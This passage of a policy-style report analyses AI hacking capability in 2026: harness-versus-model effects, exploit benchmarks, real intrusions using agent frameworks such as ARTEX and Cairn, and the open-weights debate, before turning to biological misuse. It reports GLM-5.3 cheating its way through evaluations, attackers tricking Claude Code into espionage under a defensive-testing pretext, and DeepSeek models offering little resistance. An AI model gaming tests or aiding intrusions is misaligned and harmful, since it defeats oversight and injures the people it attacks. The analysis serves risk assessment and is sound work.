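Critics replied that isolating the function was already much of the task. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models also received hints about what to look for. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would do in a full search, but argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search in the same way. That argument is reasonable, but in this test a person who already knew the answer narrowed the search.

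The test was also too easy to distinguish the models, since all eight passed. They differed widely on a subtler flaw, which had been in OpenBSD's networking code for 27 years. gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. But on a simple exercise with code that only looked unsafe, gpt-oss-120b failed and the smaller gpt-oss-20b passed. Fort calls this uneven ability "jagged". It gives an attacker a reason to try several cheap models, since one may find a flaw that another misses.

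AISLE later used small models to scan whole codebases. *System Over Model* describes the harness, which scans each file and then checks the findings, taking about a minute per file. Run from a laptop with 100 files in progress at a time, it can cover a thousand-file project in ten minutes. The prompts contain expert knowledge about one family of flaws, memory errors in C and C++. AISLE also had to do a surprising amount of engineering to make sense of the small models' output. Someone with security expertise therefore had to build into the harness some of the knowledge and processing that a stronger model would provide.

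Provos, in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, used a more flexible harness. One agent, which relies on a written journal and never reads the code, decides which specialised agent to send next. Each specialised agent starts with a fresh context window, so a long investigation doesn't overflow it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used media framework. Provos then kept the harness but switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.1 and a different target library, where it found an arithmetic error that had gone unnoticed for 18 years.

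This is good evidence that an open model in a suitable harness can find new flaws. It can't show that GLM-5.1 was as good as Opus, because the two worked on different software. Aikido gives the impression that they had the same target, writing that the harness found the 18-year-old flaw before the swap and got comparable results after it. But Provos says GLM-5.1 found that flaw.

Provos reports several signs that the model still mattered. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow. GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with roughly 10 million for the Claude models. Provos analysed the severity of the 18-year-old flaw by hand with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than GLM-5.1 for that purpose.

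Human skill mattered too. An early version of the harness found the OpenBSD flaw but could not prove it, and Provos had to steer a model through the proof. Provos knew this code unusually well, having added it, along with the flaw, to OpenBSD in 1998. After improvements to the prompts and the journal, the next investigations ran mostly without help, so the harness now contained some of what Provos had learned by steering.

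In May 2026, Iozzo varied both the model and the harness, running six models ten times each on one known flaw in several forms. In a plain harness, four open models failed on the compiled versions, which contain machine instructions instead of readable source code. With a better harness, three of them succeeded on both compiled versions. The harness had a large effect, and the design is close to ideal except that it tested only one flaw. But the better harness added guidance that came close to describing the flaw. Nobody could write such specific guidance for an undiscovered flaw, so the result probably overstates how much a harness would help in a search for new ones.

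Cheap open models can therefore detect many flaws once directed to the right code, and a harness can do much of the work of locating that code. Detecting subtle flaws still depends on which model is used, as does the performance of harnesses that leave the model to plan the search.

### Verifying a flaw

A model that declared every function unsafe would also have detected the FreeBSD flaw. After Fort published the results, a reader gave the repaired function to gpt-oss-20b, which still reported a flaw. Fort then tested the models again on both versions, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original function in every run. On the repaired function, six models with three runs each gave 12 false alarms in 18 answers, and only gpt-oss-120b was right all three times.

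Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones. A scan of a thousand functions would produce one real report and 666 false ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because a repaired function looks more like a flawed one than most code does. Even gpt-oss-120b's three correct answers out of three are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a model with a rate of 63% would get all three right about one time in twenty.

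Fort replied that these errors are why the system around the model is vital. This is a fair defence of AISLE's position, and it suits the company, which sells such a system. It also weakens the original headline, because a model that can't distinguish a flaw from its repair is of little use for detection without another layer.

Running the code can settle whether a suspected flaw is real, so the extra layer doesn't have to be another opinion from a model. gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the false alarm in all three runs, so asking them again would not have helped. Provos's harness forms a hypothesis from the code, then builds a small test program to see whether the suspected error occurs, and attempts a test of the complete system only if the small one succeeds. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied flaws that had already been fixed,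 and accepted a crash as proof only if it occurred in the old version of the software and not in the repaired one.

Software like this can run without an advanced model, though a model still has to write a test that triggers the flaw. The software must also be hard to cheat. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks in some of the company Irregular's evaluations and violated instructions in others. Xiao and colleagues had a second agent rerun submitted exploits and look for tampering with the test.

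False alarms do less damage to attackers than to defenders. A defender who sends hundreds of false reports to volunteer maintainers wastes their time and loses their trust, while an attacker who tests privately wastes only computing power. Expert triage, which AISLE considers a large part of its system's value, therefore matters more to a company that reports flaws than to a criminal who needs one that can be exploited.

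### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Fort also asked the cheap models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible answers about which defences applied and which general technique would work. None found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a limit on the amount of data, although several proposed alternatives. Fort did not test any of these and acknowledges that exploiting flaws may depend more on having the best models than detecting them does.

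Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured the difference using 18 recently fixed flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Six Claude models worked in the same harness, which provided a command line and a text editor but no internet access. For each flaw, the model received the published fix and versions of the program from before and after it. The models had three attempts to cause a crash and then three to turn a working crash into an exploit.

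| Model | Flaws for which it caused a crash | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 |

The two models produced fairly similar numbers of crashes but very different numbers of exploits. Mythos Preview's three additional crashes could account for at most three of its six additional exploits, so at least half of the difference in exploits arose after the crash.

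On 21 Windows flaws, without access to source code, Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 18. Mythos Preview gained full control of the computer in eight cases, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, while Opus 4.8 never did. Opus came close several times but could not combine the parts of the attack. A harness that helped with that might have let it succeed in some cases, but this study used only one minimal harness for each target.

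Counting the best of three attempts also hides how reliable a model is. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so on one. A weaker model can make up some of the difference with more attempts if it sometimes succeeds.

Anthropic sells models and AISLE sells a system, and each company's results favour what it sells. A US government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives some independent support to Anthropic's view. It compares GLM-5.2 with closed models in the same simple agent loop on two tests. One consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software. The other, ExploitBench, is based on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code. The model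 receives the flawed version and the fix, and scores points for each stage it reaches, out of 16, on the way to full control.

| Model | Capture-the-flag puzzles | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles and much worse at exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives a related reason why people underestimated Mythos Preview: both models scored so close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them that the results hardly differed.

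CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests. Members of the public would have faced those safeguards, so the practical gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models was smaller for a criminal than it appears in the table.

An average over stages can also hide whether a model ever completes an exploit. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but gained full control in none of the 41 cases. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average. K3's partial progress would help an expert who could complete the exploit, but would help a novice much less.

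Open models soon got past this point. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 is level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but well behind it on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). Anthropic's study showed the same pattern, though GLM-5.2 had a larger gap at the later stage. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits autonomously. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic, where they work, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this.

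### An open model in a simple harness

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) is the strongest public demonstration. Mozilla publishes the source code of its security fixes before the repaired version of Firefox reaches users, so anyone can study a fix while people are still running the flawed version. The paper tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws during this period. Ament, Edelman and Barry work at Epoch AI, which neither develops leading models nor sells a security harness.

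According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. After one instruction to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, it worked without help. It identified which changes concerned security, although Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements, and selected which flaws to use.

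GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The flaw revealed by a published fix was often not enough for a working attack, because Firefox has further protections. For the most recent versions, the model had to combine that flaw with an unpublished one. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the next release.

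Attacking Firefox therefore didn't require an elaborate harness. The experiment used only one model and one harness, so it can't show how much difference better tools would have made or whether a weaker model could have done the same. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of 41 cases, and the two results together suggest that the weights were decisive. This is an inference, because the two tests used different software and budgets.

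The $1,000 price also excludes the cost of making the experiment work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The six final attacks would account for about $6,000 of that. A criminal would not need a research-quality environment but would probably have to pay for some failed experiments.

The same approach failed on Chrome, despite about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and they suggest Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later. Nobody can say which missing input caused the failure until someone runs the Chrome test with both models in more than one harness.

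There is less evidence on how the harness affects writing exploits than on how it affects detecting flaws, because the large comparisons of exploit writing use one simple harness throughout. A better harness may well help. Tencent's harness raised GLM-5.1's score on CyberGym by 15.3 points, though CyberGym only tests whether a model can cause a crash. In the simple harnesses tested so far, better models have made the most difference in getting from a crash to taking control.

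### Sustaining a long attack

Breaking into one program is seldom enough for an attacker to reach their goal. To test the rest of an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first access to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path.

AISI compared open and closed models on this network and on 70 shorter tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. On the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

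AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. But Irregular's tests had similar results. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 performed best on bounded technical tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributed the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks.

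GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the network and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and persist over a long task, which a harness might help with. Running the same models with and without context trimming or a maintained plan would help distinguish these explanations. If a better harness got GLM-5.2 past step 11, its trouble was at least partly with persistence. If it stalled in every good harness, the weights more likely lacked a necessary skill.

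According to UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, K3 would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about the same as the best closed models had in a single attempt. On a simulated network, an attacker could therefore make up for the weaker model by paying for ten runs, but a real company might notice the first failure and block the attacker's way in. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a guaranteed path through it, so it resembles a small, neglected network much more than a well-defended one.

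The open models GLM-5.2 and K3 lagged on long attacks in the summer, but the best open model may no longer do so, because Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests.

### What the lag estimates assume about the harness

Estimates of how far open models trail in hacking depend on how much effort testers put into *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to optimise its set-up for the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

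TrustedSec's *Benchmarking self hosted LLMs for offensive security* calls its pass rates a lower bound for a similar reason. The security company gave models plain descriptions of their tools, without examples, to measure what they could work out on their own. Better descriptions, which an attacker has every reason to write, would probably raise the scores, especially for models that had the necessary attack knowledge but wrote their tool requests in the wrong form.

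Testing all models with the same harness can also misrepresent the difference between them. If the harness suits closed models better, some of the open models' apparent lag comes from the harness. The test could also understate the lag, since attackers who use a closed model through its developer's product may have a better harness than the testers gave it. CAISI notes that its scores on a coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suspects that its prompts, harness and token limits are the cause.

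Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.3, which its *Open-weight models* identifies as the best open model at the time on its combined measure of hacking ability. That lag is longer than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, even though GLM-5.3 is the stronger model. One likely reason is that closed models had advanced quickly in the meantime. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The two organisations also used different tests, and a combined score that gives more weight to exploits would show a longer lag.

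### Which stages an attacker can skip

A defender has to search the whole program and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one flaw and can often rely on someone else to find it. The published fixes used in the Firefox tests point directly to recently discovered flaws, so the attacker can skip most of the broad search that AISLE and Hacktron built their systems to do. The attacker can also verify an exploit more simply, by running it against a private copy of the software.

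The remaining work is building the exploit and, for some goals, sustaining a long operation. Better models in simple harnesses have made the clearest difference at these stages, so the claim that the system matters more than the model is best supported at other stages, where an attacker needs less help. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were still weak at exploit building and long operations in the summer of 2026. By releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave anyone who could run the model much of the missing ability, and the attacks on Firefox needed little other software. For a long attack on a defended network, an attacker with the model may still need a harness that keeps the operation on course and enough skill to recover when it fails.

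## Cyberattacks with open-source agent frameworks in 2026

From August 2026, spies and criminals broke into companies and government bodies with agent frameworks that anyone could download for free. Investigators named three of these frameworks, ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. Unlike most simulated attacks, these attacks took place on real networks with real defenders. But nobody controlled which model each attacker used or what other resources the attacker had, so it is harder to tell how much the weights contributed.

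### What the frameworks do

All three are tools for penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weak points. An operator gives the framework a target and a goal, such as getting into a company's network. Agents then plan the attack, search for weaknesses and try to get in with existing hacking tools. Sabin explains that the agents share their findings and adjust when something fails, so they can work around the clock with little supervision.

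According to the FBI, ARTEX can connect to many models, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) reports that ARTEX's main agent hands work to planning and working agents, which keep a shared record of what they have learned. CyberStrikeAI plans on the attacker's server, and the program it leaves on a victim's computer contains no AI and only carries out commands.

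Legitimate testers use these frameworks too. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet that probably belonged to attackers, and many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers. In Teece's terms, a framework like this is close to a generic asset, since downloading one reveals little about what the user intends to do with it.

### The reported attacks

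The security company CrowdStrike described the largest campaign. Vapor Panda, a China-based espionage group first identified in 2021, began using ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and 19 American organisations in industries such as defence, semiconductors and pharmaceuticals. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of its targets, or under 5%, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

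The methods were familiar, and some depended on material that Vapor Panda already had. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent data leaked from the organisation's mail server in 2022. The agent used it to read mailboxes, then reached the internal network using a key that the operator traced to a 2024 leak. Someone who downloaded the same model and framework would not have had these files. The operator also directed the agents at decision points. CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, without changing the group's basic mission.

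The FBI's notice of 13 November covers a wider range of ARTEX attacks, by several kinds of attacker, since at least August. Some attacks went from choosing a target to privileged access (control of an account with wide powers) in under three hours. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

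The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. But the most detailed accounts are of attackers who already had some expertise. Kaspersky, another security company, investigated a campaign that used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. As Zorz recounts, the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and waited two weeks before installing the agent. It then took three to four days to gain control of the accounts that administer the whole network. The agent sped up the later stages of the attack.

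Attackers have used Cairn for spying and theft. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups that have used it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one campaign in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). In August and September, the campaign's Chinese-speaking operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at ten. EconoTimes reports in *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) that the researchers could not link every operation to a particular target. Google found Cairn in an attack on the American aerospace industry.

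Ten organisations out of 19 for Cairn is a much higher share than nine out of 200 for ARTEX, but this doesn't show that Cairn works better. The operators may have chosen their targets more carefully, and Unit 42 may have missed targets where the attack failed early.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than older attacks, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

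CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Kaspersky and Google all sell defences, so they gain from alarm about AI attacks, but they also see activity on customers' networks that few others can. The FBI and the British agency have no products to sell. However, the FBI's notice is based partly on published research, so it does not independently confirm everything the companies report.

### A chronology

The table lists the attacks alongside the main releases. The dates for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come from the open-model timeline in Lambert's lecture.

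| Date (2026) | Models and frameworks | Attacks and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3; ARTEX appears on GitHub | |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | First known ARTEX attacks; Unit 42's Cairn campaign begins |
| 2 September | | Unit 42 describes an attack in which AI agents breached a company's network within hours |
| 7 October | | CrowdStrike reports the ARTEX attacks on South Korean finance |
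| 8 October | ARTEX's developer takes the code off GitHub | |
| 17 October | | Vapor Panda starts using ARTEX |
| 19–20 October | | Snorre and Arghire report on Cairn |
| 29 October | | CrowdStrike reports on Vapor Panda |
| 2 November | | Kaspersky reports on CyberStrikeAI |
| 4 November | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| 12–13 November | | Unit 42 reports on Cairn; the FBI and Amazon report on ARTEX |
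| 16 November | | Google reports the aerospace attack |
| 24 November | | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports a rise since September |
| 5 December | | The FBI issues a second warning |

The FBI says ARTEX was released in July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says August. Attackers were using it within weeks of either date. The second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean what is usually called AI. It describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

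### Which models the attackers ran

Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations. The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their low cost, their ability, and the absence of noticeable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. Vapor Panda also ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial subscription model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Unit 42 tags its report on Cairn with DeepSeek's name, which suggests that those attackers used DeepSeek too, though it is unclear how much.

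The FBI names only the Flash family, and versions within a family can differ greatly. Which version the attackers used matters for the debate about open weights. If they used V4.1-Flash, which far outscored Kimi K3 on Moonshot's exploit tasks, they had one of the strongest open models for this work. If they used an older and weaker version, the attacks needed much less ability than the best open models offered.

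An attacker who uses an open-weight model also may not need its weights to be open. DeepSeek sells access to its models, and a framework can connect to that service as easily as to a private copy. An attacker who paid DeepSeek directly could have done the same if the company had never published the weights. Publication still gives attackers a fallback, because if DeepSeek closes an account, the customer can go to another hosting company or rent machines and run a copy.

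Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the average prices in AISI's simulated attacks, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus. A spy agency could easily afford either. For 200 attacks of that size, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000. This comparison is rough, because the working agents used additional tokens and many attacks probably ended early.

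Attackers had run agents on closed models well before ARTEX existed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, mostly from common hacking tools, and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

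So a harmful agent does not require open weights, but a closed developer can act against one. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims, though it acted only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The model's mistakes also limited the attackers to some extent, since it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

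Some attackers combine open and closed models. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign that used DeepSeek to analyse targets and revise attacks, and Claude Code to run commands on computers the attackers had already compromised. Here too, the attackers misled Claude about their purpose. An open model can therefore make a closed one more useful to an attacker by doing the work that the closed one would refuse.

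In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) predicted in July that attackers would not rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor those models and block attackers who use them. DeepSeek dominates on attackers' installations, which fits this prediction, although its low price could explain that equally well. Saxe also argues that skilled attack teams could already penetrate any organisation they chose, even without AI. AI helps such teams mainly by letting them attack more targets at once, as CrowdStrike found with Vapor Panda.

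### What caused the rise

Sam Rubin of Unit 42 emphasises better open weights as the explanation for the attacks. He told Sabin that open models were getting close to the best closed ones and, combined with ARTEX and Cairn, were "really hitting organizations hard". The timing fits, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out just before or during the first reported attacks. But attackers mostly chose a cheap DeepSeek model instead. Much of what they did, such as trying stolen passwords on many systems, did not require the ability to build new exploits, which GLM-5.3 had gained. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have caused the attacks of August to October, because its weights were not yet public.

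Ready-made frameworks could explain the rise even if models had barely improved. The attackers in Anthropic's case had to build their own framework, whereas Vapor Panda could download one. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI tools before ARTEX, although suitable models and general-purpose harnesses already existed. If even an experienced espionage group waited for a ready-made tool, convenience may matter more than the simplicity of the basic loop suggests. But when the framework appeared may also have depended on the models, because developers have little reason to publish an attack framework, and attackers little reason to adopt it, until models can run it reasonably well.

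An ordinary agent framework could also carry out part of an attack. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* summarises another Unit 42 case, in which the attacker ran DeepSeek in a framework called Hermes Agent. The agent found targets and weaknesses without help, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. It is impossible to know from one case whether a purpose-built framework would have completed the attack or the model was too weak.

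Withdrawing the original ARTEX code did little once attackers had copies. The developer, who had intended ARTEX for authorised testing, removed the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, and Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days later. Modified copies remained on other sites, and there was also a commercial version, ARTEX PRO. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Not all belonged to attackers, and publicity about the attacks may have led many security researchers to install ARTEX.

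Stolen or illicitly resold model access made the attacks cheaper and sometimes gave attackers a better model than they could otherwise use. Amazon observed thefts of keys, which can help explain how fast the attacks spread. The thefts explain less convincingly how the attacks began, because someone needs a working agent before it can steal access for others, and because DeepSeek's models cost so little anyway.

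Better detection may account for part of the apparent rise, since investigators were bound to find more of these operations once they knew what to look for. They saw many of them only because the attackers were careless. In the Hermes case, the agent started a file server that exposed its working files, which let Unit 42 read the attacker's full set of tools. Snorre's evidence came from control panels that their owners had left open. ARTEX is also noisy, and some of its traffic contains its name. More careful attackers could be using the same tools without appearing in any report, so the published counts may be too low even if they exaggerate the rate of growth.

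Attention to AI can also lead people to blame it for unrelated problems. Microsoft, American banks, air traffic control and others had failures in the week of the FBI's first notice, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports no evidence linking any of them to ARTEX. Around the same time, someone put malicious code on about 178 organisations' websites within a day, apparently without using AI.

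Detection alone can't explain the rise, though. The thefts in South Korea and the break-ins at government bodies were real, and the agents' own records show that they did much of the work. Most plausibly, cheap models had become good enough for ordinary attacks, free frameworks then made those models easy to use, and stolen access added to the scale. In that case, the models and frameworks were complements, and the rise can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

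### Lambert's argument about an open Mythos

In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that releasing Claude Mythos with open weights in April would have done little serious harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats and reconsiders that argument. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability, and that although its weights had been public for over a month, there was little public evidence that much had changed. An open Mythos would have caused more attacks, in Lambert's view, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". On this argument, predictions of catastrophe were testable and looked likely to fail.

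A wave of disclosures then revealed serious flaws in widely used software, and people in the industry called it "Black October". When critics also told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster, he quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. Lambert considered the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable.

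Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it and not being a security expert. The main revision was to the word "fine", because Lambert now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. "Fine" would understate that change to anyone who had not already expected a turbulent period. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the safety community who had described a new era of instability in measured terms.

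One of Lambert's better points is that finding the exploit was only one step in the attack on Firefox that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. This obstacle is real but fairly small for criminals who already do that. The response to the October disclosures also partly supports Lambert, since it was strained but functioning, and defenders were finding and repairing flaws as well as suffering from them.

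Cyberattacks did tolerable damage in autumn 2026, but this doesn't show that the damage would have been tolerable if criminals had received Mythos Preview's weights in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws for about four months. In April, criminals could have looked for those flaws before anyone fixed them.

A month was also too short to judge by. Unit 42 studied Cairn operations that took place in August and September but did not publish its findings until 12 November, at least six weeks after the operations ended. The later reports do not refute Lambert, however. Most of the known attacks used cheap DeepSeek models and familiar methods, so they are weak evidence of what attackers would do with a Mythos-class model.

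### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to separate the model's effect from the framework's would be to test GLM-5.3 and an open model from early 2026, each in both ARTEX and a simple agent loop, against the same defended test network. If the older model did nearly as well as GLM-5.3 in ARTEX, the framework would be the likelier cause of the rise. If GLM-5.3 did nearly as well in the simple loop as in ARTEX, the weights would be the likelier cause. If only GLM-5.3 in ARTEX succeeded, attackers would have needed both the newer model and the framework.

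Attackers' own records could establish which exact model versions they used, whether they sent requests to the developer, another host or a private machine, and which model was running when an attack succeeded. Many successful attacks through DeepSeek's own service would suggest that cheap access with weak safeguards mattered more than the publication of the weights. Successful attacks run with private copies whose safeguards had been removed would suggest that publishing the weights did matter.

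The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November is a natural experiment. If the model's ability was holding attackers back, many should switch to K3.1 Pro, and a larger share of their attacks should succeed even with the same framework. If they stay with DeepSeek Flash, they may not need a better model for their attacks, or they may find K3.1 Pro too expensive. Comparing attackers who use stolen access with those who pay would help distinguish the two explanations, since price matters less to thieves. Investigators could also learn how much stolen access matters by watching what happens when a provider cancels a batch of stolen keys. If the attacks stop, the access was hard to replace, but if the same attackers return within hours using an open model, they were mainly using stolen access to save money.

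The number of ARTEX attacks doesn't measure how much total hacking has grown. ARTEX did not exist before the summer, so its count started from zero, and some of its users would otherwise have attacked by hand or with other tools. A better measure is the number of confirmed break-ins by any method, from a source whose reporting rules have not changed. Investigators could also search their records from before August for general signs of an AI agent, such as rapid corrections to failed requests. If they found nearly as much of this activity in those records, better detection would explain most of the apparent rise.

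## Biological misuse: laboratory skill, materials and equipment

The attackers of 2026 downloaded their agent frameworks and bought or stole most of the other things they needed. Someone trying to cause biological harm would also need things that can't be downloaded. Such a project has five broad stages: knowledge, design, materials, hands-on work and testing. A model can do much of the work in the first two, but in the others it can only advise a person or direct machines that somebody has already built and stocked.

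*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. That conclusion is now dated, as Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But the 2024 paper also noted that information is only one part of what it takes to cause harm, which remains true however good the models become.

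### Skill that is hard to write down

Written instructions leave out much of what their author knows. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied this *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. They defined its opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can express in words or symbols and therefore store and copy (quoted in Physics Today). They argued that if every weapons designer stopped work and trained no successor, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent part of it.

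Physicists on the original atomic bomb project underestimated the engineering work it required. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering.

Biological weapons programmes had similar trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concluded from the American and Soviet programmes that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success. A later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon designed in Russia. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. The local staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge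 until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

Tacit knowledge can belong to one person, who may not be aware of it, or to a team, in which case it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that covert groups usually start with little relevant expertise, and that the secrecy they need makes learning harder. Novices also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

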